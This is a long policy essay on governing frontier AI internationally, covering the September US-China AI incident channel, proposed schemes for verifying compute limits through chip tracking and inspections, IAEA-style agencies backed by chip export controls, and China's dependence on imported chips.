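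In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talking. American officials tend to treat a hotline as a safety device, whereas China has treated contact as something that depends on good relations and can be withdrawn over bad behaviour. If China treats the AI channel the same way, it may close the line during the kind of crisis the line is meant for. Keeping chip controls out of the talks lowers that risk, but Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so they will probably come up.

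The September agreement acknowledges the general problem. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

### Warnings without limits

The channel could reduce the risk of conflict, because it gives a government a way to explain an accident before the other side retaliates. But it puts no limit on development, so like the voluntary standards it offers weak protection against loss of control. In the race game, the channel adds no penalty for racing, and it raises the chance of detection only if the racer chooses to disclose what it is doing. Neither side can learn much from the other's silence, because the other side may have had no incident, failed to notice one, or decided not to report it.

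The Trump administration does not intend to expand the talks beyond this. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In New York, Bessent said the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*.

Defenders of the channel can reply that any serious limit on AI would need the consent of both the US and China, and that the two governments are at least talking. An analyst named Teng told China Daily that Washington and Moscow had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and that cooperation on AI could likewise be limited to shared dangers such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups. ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, thought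 working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms might make stability less dependent on the two presidents. Beijing also shows signs of real concern. Two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because AI might escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Arms control often began with modest steps like these, but they accompanied harder negotiations that were already under way. The hotline memorandum came less than two months before the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The Incidents at Sea agreement came one day before the first limits on strategic missiles, which they had been discussing since 1969. The September texts on AI provide for no such negotiation. Nine years also passed between the hotline and the missile limits, which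 is far too long if AI is as close to developing itself as Burnham fears.

The reply is therefore right about the value of talking, but it gives little reason to expect that talking alone will lead to limits. The two governments could make the channel much better without accepting any limits. They could list the incidents that require a call, set a deadline for making it, and meet every year to review the cases, as the US and Soviet navies did from 1972.

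## Verifying limits on computing power

The talks between Washington and Beijing need no inspectors, because neither government has promised to limit anything. If a government keeps to a limit on AI development while its rival secretly races, it gets the worst payoff in the race game, so before signing it will want a good chance of detecting violations. Most proposals for binding limits rely on tracking AI chips to do this.

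### Why chips

Building a frontier AI model takes algorithms, data and computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that chips are easier to control than algorithms or data, because a chip can only be in one place at a time, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and send it abroad.

Frontier training also takes thousands of specialised data-centre chips, which developers link together and run for months. Gaming chips would do the same job much less efficiently because they exchange data with one another too slowly.

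Very few firms can make GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of chip that runs most AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the step that packages them with their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

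Counting chips does not show how they are used. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) points out that the same hardware can train a useful model or one intended for crime, and that only the code and data differ. Centrifuges pose a similar problem because they can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how states use their centrifuges, and Shavit set out to design similar checks for chips.

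### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit published the scheme in March 2023, and later ones borrow a good deal from it. It works as follows.

1. Governments follow each new chip from the factory to its buyer and enter its serial number and owner in a shared directory.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The owner keeps the copy, and the firmware stores a hash, a short code that anyone can recompute from the copy but that practically no other data would produce.
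3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in the order used, the settings, and saved versions of the model along the way.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run it came from. Inspectors repeat a few stretches of the training and see whether they end up with nearly the same weights.
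6. Once they trust the transcript, inspectors can work out how much compute the run used, what data went into it and how well the model does on agreed tests.

The repeat runs take place on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection, so the developer's data never leave it. Inspectors do not need to enter the data centre, since the owner can send the chosen servers to a neutral site. A developer's refusal to cooperate is itself evidence of wrongdoing, much like a company's refusal to be audited.

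Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so that after a month there is a 95% chance that it holds at least one. If a forbidden run used a share x of a country's chips, the chance that none of s randomly chosen chips holds a snapshot of it is (1 − 0.95x)ˢ. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors must examine about 240 chips if it used 1% of the country's chips, and about 2,400 if it used 0.1%.

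Shavit applied the same reasoning to a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. More chips or a smaller run would require more inspections. With 20 million chips, roughly today's number, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula gives about 4,600 inspectors. That would be a large agency, but governments could afford it.

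The hard part is telling a genuine transcript from a forged one. Researchers had fooled earlier versions of the test by 2023, and a state might spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit hoped that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger could not prepare for all of them. Secret tests might deter a cautious cheat, but they would not prove that a transcript is genuine.

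The scheme also would not cover every chip. Some would have to stay outside it because data-centre chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that firmware cannot reliably distinguish from AI training. Buyers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features.

Timing is also a problem, because the 30 days count from the end of the run, when the developer already has the model. Shavit concedes that people could then copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Inspectors could step in earlier by looking for runs that had reached only a fraction of the limit, but they would have to examine more chips.

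### Six layers

By 2025 researchers were looking for several independent lines of evidence of compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six, based on 18 interviews with experts. Most of the team works at RAND, an American research institute. They call each line of evidence a layer, and think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if governments built it fully.

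| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run | States may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, for example, to show whether the declared work accounts for all of it | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the analysis needs trusted clusters |
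| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather their own evidence | Third parties cannot easily check it |

At every layer, inspectors have to check the same four things: whether the declared models came from the declared training, whether they pass the required tests, whether the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did, and whether anyone has a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but find only 20% of unknown sites, a cheat will use an unknown site, and the chance of detection will be 20%.

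Redundancy helps if the layers fail independently. Six layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 98% (1 − 0.5⁶). But whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on someone inside who knows and is willing to talk, so they may well fail together. If these three count as one layer, the figure falls to 94%.

A bigger difficulty is that the technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial engineering progress, a determined state could bypass the chip features, taps and sensors. Governments could start much sooner on the layers that rely on people. Using the same illustrative numbers, these layers would catch between 50% and 88% of violations, depending on how independent they are of one another.

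Harack and colleagues come to a similar view. They ask which agreements states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project in 2025, but would need the five years before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even then, because armies will not allow inspection of their weapons and the devices move around.

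Under their plan, engineers would install verification hardware in each data centre, and states would build a shared data centre. Once all the states had examined the shared centre, it could run checks on secret material and release only the result. It is close to Shavit's trusted cluster on a larger scale.

The Oxford team tried to plan for difficult conditions. It assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms will improve fast, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. A plan that works under those conditions deserves some confidence. But the agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share an author, Miles Brundage, and no thoroughly tested version of the key devices in both plans exists yet.

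### Sites that nobody has declared

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory looked at where such systems would fail first. They sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals under three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips to monitored sites, and finding existing chips at unknown sites.

They think governments could manage to monitor known sites and track chips, because each task has a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power. If governments lose track of new chips, they can halt production at the few factories that make them. Finding unknown sites has no fallback, because governments can't shut down a site they don't know about. Yet the eight proposals pay less attention to finding these sites than to ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules.

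The evidence on unknown sites comes largely from Epoch AI, a research group. It counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them identifiable small companies and some unknown. It had located only 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

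A million chips are unlikely to be in one place, but a site with far fewer would matter. A site with 10,000 chips holds about 0.05% of the world's total. To rule out such a site from ownership records alone, governments would need records covering more than 99.95% of all chips, and Epoch AI's cover 78%. A treaty that required owners to declare their chips would raise that figure a great deal, but mostly by adding chips whose owners have nothing to hide.

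Satellite images can reveal the larger data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognising data centres in these images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts (MW), enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all the smaller sites, but the sample had only four, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

Data centres below 10 MW look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough for about 100 H100s. If a detection method wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have to investigate 200 false alarms, many of them in countries that would resent the visit.

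These figures are rougher than they look. The 10 MW limit rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. If a state is hiding sites, they cannot rule out unknown ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they acknowledge large uncertainty about what such a state could do. They consider only what is technically possible, leaving out law, commerce, sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. They also do not consider gaming chips or what should happen once inspectors find a violation.

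### What a small site could do, and when

A simple calculation shows why the smaller sites matter. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, about 40% of an H100's top speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 29,000 chip-days. Ten thousand chips would finish it in about 3 days, 1,000 chips in 29 days, 100 chips in 290 days and 16 chips in 5 years. (The halt treaty that Scher and colleagues propose bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors clusters larger than 16 H100s.)

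A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect, could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. A site with just under 10,000 chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year, so satellites alone can verify only limits higher than that. Verifying lower limits depends on tracking chips and on people willing to disclose what they know.

Algorithmic progress makes this worse every year. The table shows how long it would take to reach a capability that initially needs 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the compute needed falls threefold a year.

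| Chips | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 23 hours | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months | 67 days |

Small sites can eventually match much larger runs in the same way. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 79,000 chips running for a year, and a site of that size is hard to miss. Two years later, the same capability would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 8,800 chips could do in a year at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. After six years, about 110 chips would be enough. Better chips add to the effect, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, because the same computing power fits into a smaller building.

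The threefold rate is an assumption, and the evidence for any particular rate is patchy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or just under 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would take more than three years, instead of two, before a 10,000-chip site could achieve the capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

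But 10¹⁹ FLOP is tiny by frontier standards. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han's measurements could therefore understate progress at the frontier. The same pattern is somewhat reassuring for inspectors, however, because a new method that cuts the compute needed for the largest runs to a quarter may hardly help a developer who has only a hundred chips. The estimates in the later columns of the table may therefore be too pessimistic for the smallest sites.

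Progress may also have sped up during 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (here, OpenAI's own code) after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

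Loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they use it more efficiently, so these data do not show that the compute needed for a given capability is falling seven times as fast as before. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the jump is OpenAI catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts that OpenAI's sample of test text is small.

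Thirteen models are too few to settle the question, but a treaty that reviewed its compute threshold only once a year would rely on the catching-up explanation being right. If better methods explain even a good part of the change, the threshold could be badly out of date before the first review.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would handle algorithmic progress well, because loss measures the result of training instead of one ingredient, such as computing power. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, warns in a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such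 as writing code and solving science problems.

That omission is large. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the company's progress came almost entirely from later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open models with the same loss, capability still grew about half as fast as it did among the best open models. If that holds for the leading companies too, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A cap on loss would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a foreign government can count chips as they leave a factory but cannot measure a model's loss without being allowed to run the model.

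### Secrets and suspicion

Few companies or armies would willingly let a rival government run their best models. Confidentiality is a problem even for a friendly evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence Anthropic had shared about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers.

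METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and tell readers where these depended on redacted evidence. That works reasonably well for readers who trust METR, but a Chinese ministry would have no reason to take an American evaluator's word about an American company, and the US government would have no reason to take a Chinese evaluator's word about a Chinese one. Such conclusions are of little use to rival governments without some way to check the evidence.

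Military secrecy makes verification harder. A treaty could exempt military data centres, as the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence, but a state could then move forbidden training to a military site. If the treaty covers military data centres, inspectors get close to intelligence work and weapons planning. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle for some agreements. They advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least let inspectors visit a data centre without entering a military base.

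Most of the technical schemes try to avoid the problem by having a machine do the inspection. The developer's model and data go into the trusted cluster, which outputs only a verdict. This protects the developer from a curious inspector, but both sides must then trust the machine and whoever made it. American companies design most of the leading chips, so China might reasonably fear that a logging feature in one of them also sends data to American intelligence. The United States might fear that Chinese engineers, who have physical access to the chips in their own buildings, have altered them to log false data.

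Shavit saw some hope in physical evidence, because most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that an inspector could find later. Open designs for the security parts would also let both sides look for backdoors. But a state still needs to know that a given chip matches the published design, and Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that need more research. For hardware already in use, they consider external devices, such as network taps, more promising, because the two sides can vet them together and build them solely for verification.

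Some of the chip features proposed for verification would block forbidden work automatically, so whoever controls them might also be able to shut down a rival's data centres in a dispute. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any such action. This protects a state from its rivals, but a violator's allies could delay the response while the forbidden run continues.

Both sides would probably want to take the equipment apart and attack it for a long time before relying on it. They could begin without a treaty. Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies practise chip inspections with outside groups and that governments help to build neutral clusters, neither of which requires anyone to accept a limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would shrink 243-fold in the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for preparation. Equipment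 designed only for today's giant data centres would then miss the smaller ones that could reach the same capability.

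## An inspection agency backed by control of chip supply

Methods for monitoring chips are useful only if someone applies them and countries that fail the checks are penalized. Proposals since 2023 have tried to meet both needs by combining an agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, with a ban on selling advanced AI chips to countries outside the system. The ban is the more original part because it would stop a country from starting to build a model, whereas most penalties for racing would come after the model was built.

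### Certifying countries instead of companies

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power and exempt smaller ones. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then write it into law.

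UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But the three OpenAI leaders had not explained why a country would let the inspectors in, or what would happen if it refused.

Three months later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies.

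1. The organisation sets minimum standards for national regulators. A regulator might have to license every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, every firm that trains such models and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country inspects its own developers. A small country can ask the organisation to do this for it.
3. The organisation audits the country, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them.
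4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and refuse to sell them advanced chips.
5. In the stricter version, a country must write these trade bans into its own law to be certified at all.

The stricter version addresses a common weakness of sanctions. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so each government waits for the others to act. If the bans are already law everywhere, governments have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them.

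Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. A task force on money laundering also audits countries, and Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. They also note that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain a good part of that improvement.

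Leaving inspections to national regulators protects trade secrets, because no foreign official needs to see how a company trains its models. But the organisation then relies on a regulator whose own government may want the company to win. Like the Council of Europe's convention, the scheme also leaves out military AI, so a government could put its most dangerous project under the defence ministry and keep its certificate.

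The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can see that a plane belongs to a banned airline, but not that an uncertified model wrote part of the software in a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Most of the pressure would therefore have to come from withholding chips.

### Domestic rules, an agency and a chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a three-part system built around chips, as well as a separate joint development project.

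Under the domestic rules, a company planning to train a model with more than about 10²⁶ FLOP would first have to tell its government. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission, as companies do before launching a rocket. It would have to protect its model from theft, and Belfield notes that in 2024 no company's security could reliably stop criminal gangs. Operators of large data centres would report how customers used them. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and the regulator could refuse its release. A company that did not cooperate would not be allowed to accumulate the chips.

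Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time, so that the rules cover only a few of the largest models. This keeps the burden on industry low, but it lets more capable models escape the rules, as algorithmic progress already does. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues cite estimates in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the threshold also doubled each year, a developer who stayed just below it could, after two years, train a model equivalent to one that once needed 40 times the original threshold. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

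**An International AI Agency.** The agency would align these national rules, check that countries and companies follow them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, it would monitor individual companies and data centres. Belfield wanted it to grow out of the national AI safety institutes and the series of AI summits. It would begin by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised, then monitor chips remotely, and try on-site inspections last. The summits have turned away from catastrophic risk since Belfield wrote in 2024, so building the agency this way now looks likely to take longer.

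A **Secure Chips Agreement** would be modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to those countries unless IAEA safeguards apply. In Belfield's version, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the AI agency had found compliant. A country found noncompliant could start buying again once it returned to compliance.

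The agreement would begin with a register of chips, which Belfield thinks could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would then record who is responsible for each chip whenever it is sold, and later require chips that can confirm their location or stop working if their owner loses permission. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so most of the trade would not change.

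Few governments would need to agree, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The United States and its allies have also restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, so much of the system for controlling supply already exists.

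Belfield argues that countries cannot escape by stockpiling chips, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. This is true for a country trying to stay at the frontier, but old chips still work, and better algorithms let them do more each year. A country willing to reach a dangerous capability three years after the leaders could do so with the chips it already has.

### What happened with nuclear inspections

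The IAEA dates from 1957, and 178 of the 193 UN members had joined by the time Belfield wrote. Under the NPT, a country without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing.

If the inspectors find a problem, they report it to the agency's board of 35 governments, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto that. The NPT recognises the same five countries as nuclear powers and does not require them to accept full safeguards, though they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection.

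Iraq showed that inspectors could check everything a country declared and still miss a weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its nuclear complex at Tuwaitha regularly in the 1980s and reported no diversion of material. After the 1991 Gulf War, teams with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice, but countries can choose whether to sign it. The agency also began to consider evidence from national intelligence services. Undeclared data centres, which researchers find hardest to rule out, would be the AI equivalent of Iraq's secret buildings.

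Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was breaking its commitments, but the UN Security Council was slow to act. North Korea signed a safeguards agreement in 1992, and within months samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, and the agency's board referred it to the Security Council in 1993. The Council merely urged it to comply. North Korea left the agency in 1994, expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, 13 years after the referral. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

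Iran's case is more mixed. An opposition group exposed its hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the board referred Iran to the Council in 2006. Sanctions followed, and a 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal, but the United States left it in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and restricted inspections. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for the country's enriched uranium.

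Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and nuclear inspections are probably part of the reason. They work well for countries that do not much want a bomb but want to be sure that their neighbours are not building one. Many countries may feel the same way about AI. But the response to a determined nuclear violator took years, whereas a hidden data centre could finish a forbidden training run in days.

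The nuclear agency also struggles to keep up with its work. In 2019, its director general, Yukiya Amano, blamed budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology, as Quartz reported. An AI agency would have to deal with a technology that spreads faster.

### The countries with the chips and the veto

The nuclear powers wrote a treaty under which inspectors would mainly visit other countries. That made some sense, because the aim was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. But the greatest danger from AI comes from the countries that already lead in it, the United States and China, and an agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would inspect every country except those two.

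Trager and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that the permanent members of the Security Council agree that other countries shouldn't have nuclear weapons but have diverging interests in AI. Their proposed organisation would therefore bypass the Council, and each member country would enforce the rules through its own trade law. This avoids the veto but doesn't make the two leading countries any easier to punish.

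American frontier companies depend on foreign suppliers, so in principle other countries could cut the United States off. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American protection, as Belfield points out, and would be unlikely to risk it over an AI audit. American companies' main promises to the White House in 2026 were voluntary, so a strict auditor would probably refuse to certify the country. Under the stricter rules, Britain and Japan would then have to ban American AI products, but they would be much more likely to soften the rules or leave the agreement. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few large markets left, others could follow, weakening or ending the agreement.

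China would probably not be a member. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely, because China is angry about the export controls and Americans fear espionage. The United States would then supervise itself, and China, the other leading country, would not be inspected. Ho and colleagues similarly expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think agreements to manage smaller rivalries may be feasible.

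In the race game, a penalty deters a racer only if the chance of detection (p) times the size of the penalty (F) is greater than 1. Suppose a country that imports all its chips would lose 3 points if its supply were cut off. A 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter it (pF = 1.5). If a country that makes its own chips would lose only 0.5 points, even certain detection would not be enough (pF = 0.5).

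The scheme is therefore better suited to the countries behind the leaders. A deal between Washington and Beijing might gain a couple of years, and control of chips could extend that. It could also prevent what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by not regulating them, because such a country would have few other places to buy chips. In September 2026 Huawei paused its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

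### How much China still depends on imports

The leverage that control of chip supply gives over China depends on how well Chinese industry can replace foreign chips. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, they used satellite images to study Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China.

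They estimated the power capacity of each building from the type, size and number of cooling units outside, and took moving fans and water vapour as signs that a building was running. Then they used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the total is roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

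Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at its Horinger site, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei's lag behind Nvidia has been attributed to American export controls. The gap between Horinger and the largest site will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an increase of about three quarters. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would more than quadruple over the same period.

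Comparing two sites is a poor way to compare two countries. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about eight Horingers. But wider estimates also favour the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates a much wider gap, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, so neither deserves much confidence as a precise figure.

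Control of chip supply still constrains China, but it does not hold China below a safe level. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, Horinger could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, and Colossus 2 could finish one in less than three. Both sites could therefore easily cross Belfield's threshold, and Horinger would need less than nine hours to cross the 10²⁴ FLOP that Trager and colleagues suggest. A shortage of chips does limit how many large runs a country can attempt and how many copies of a model it can use at once. This could matter a great deal if those copies do AI research, because the country with more chips could run more of them.

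So far the shortage has not left China's models as far behind as its chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors but at parity with China in AI models. This may be partly because Chinese developers have got around the controls. Parekh's newsletter post about Huawei, *AI* (2026), lists three routes: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. The US government and American AI companies moved against all three in November 2026. A chip agreement would have to cover rented chips as well as exports. Trager and colleagues' proposal would do this by barring licensed data centres from serving unlicensed firms.

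China's dependence on foreign chips will also shrink. Its main bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Nvidia's lead in performance per unit of memory should grow over the same years, so Huawei would remain far behind. Still, a government that wants to trade chips for inspections has more leverage now than it will have later.

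### Models that anyone can download

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, while uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. Belfield replies that inspectors can monitor the data centres where AI is trained, much as they monitor enrichment plants. But Belfield accepts that the finished model may well be intangible, and a supply agreement can do little about it once it exists.

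Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers would have a little memory left over to run it. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres that have at least 1,000 chips. Someone with sixteen could therefore download a model trained on tens of thousands of chips and remove its safeguards without the agency noticing.

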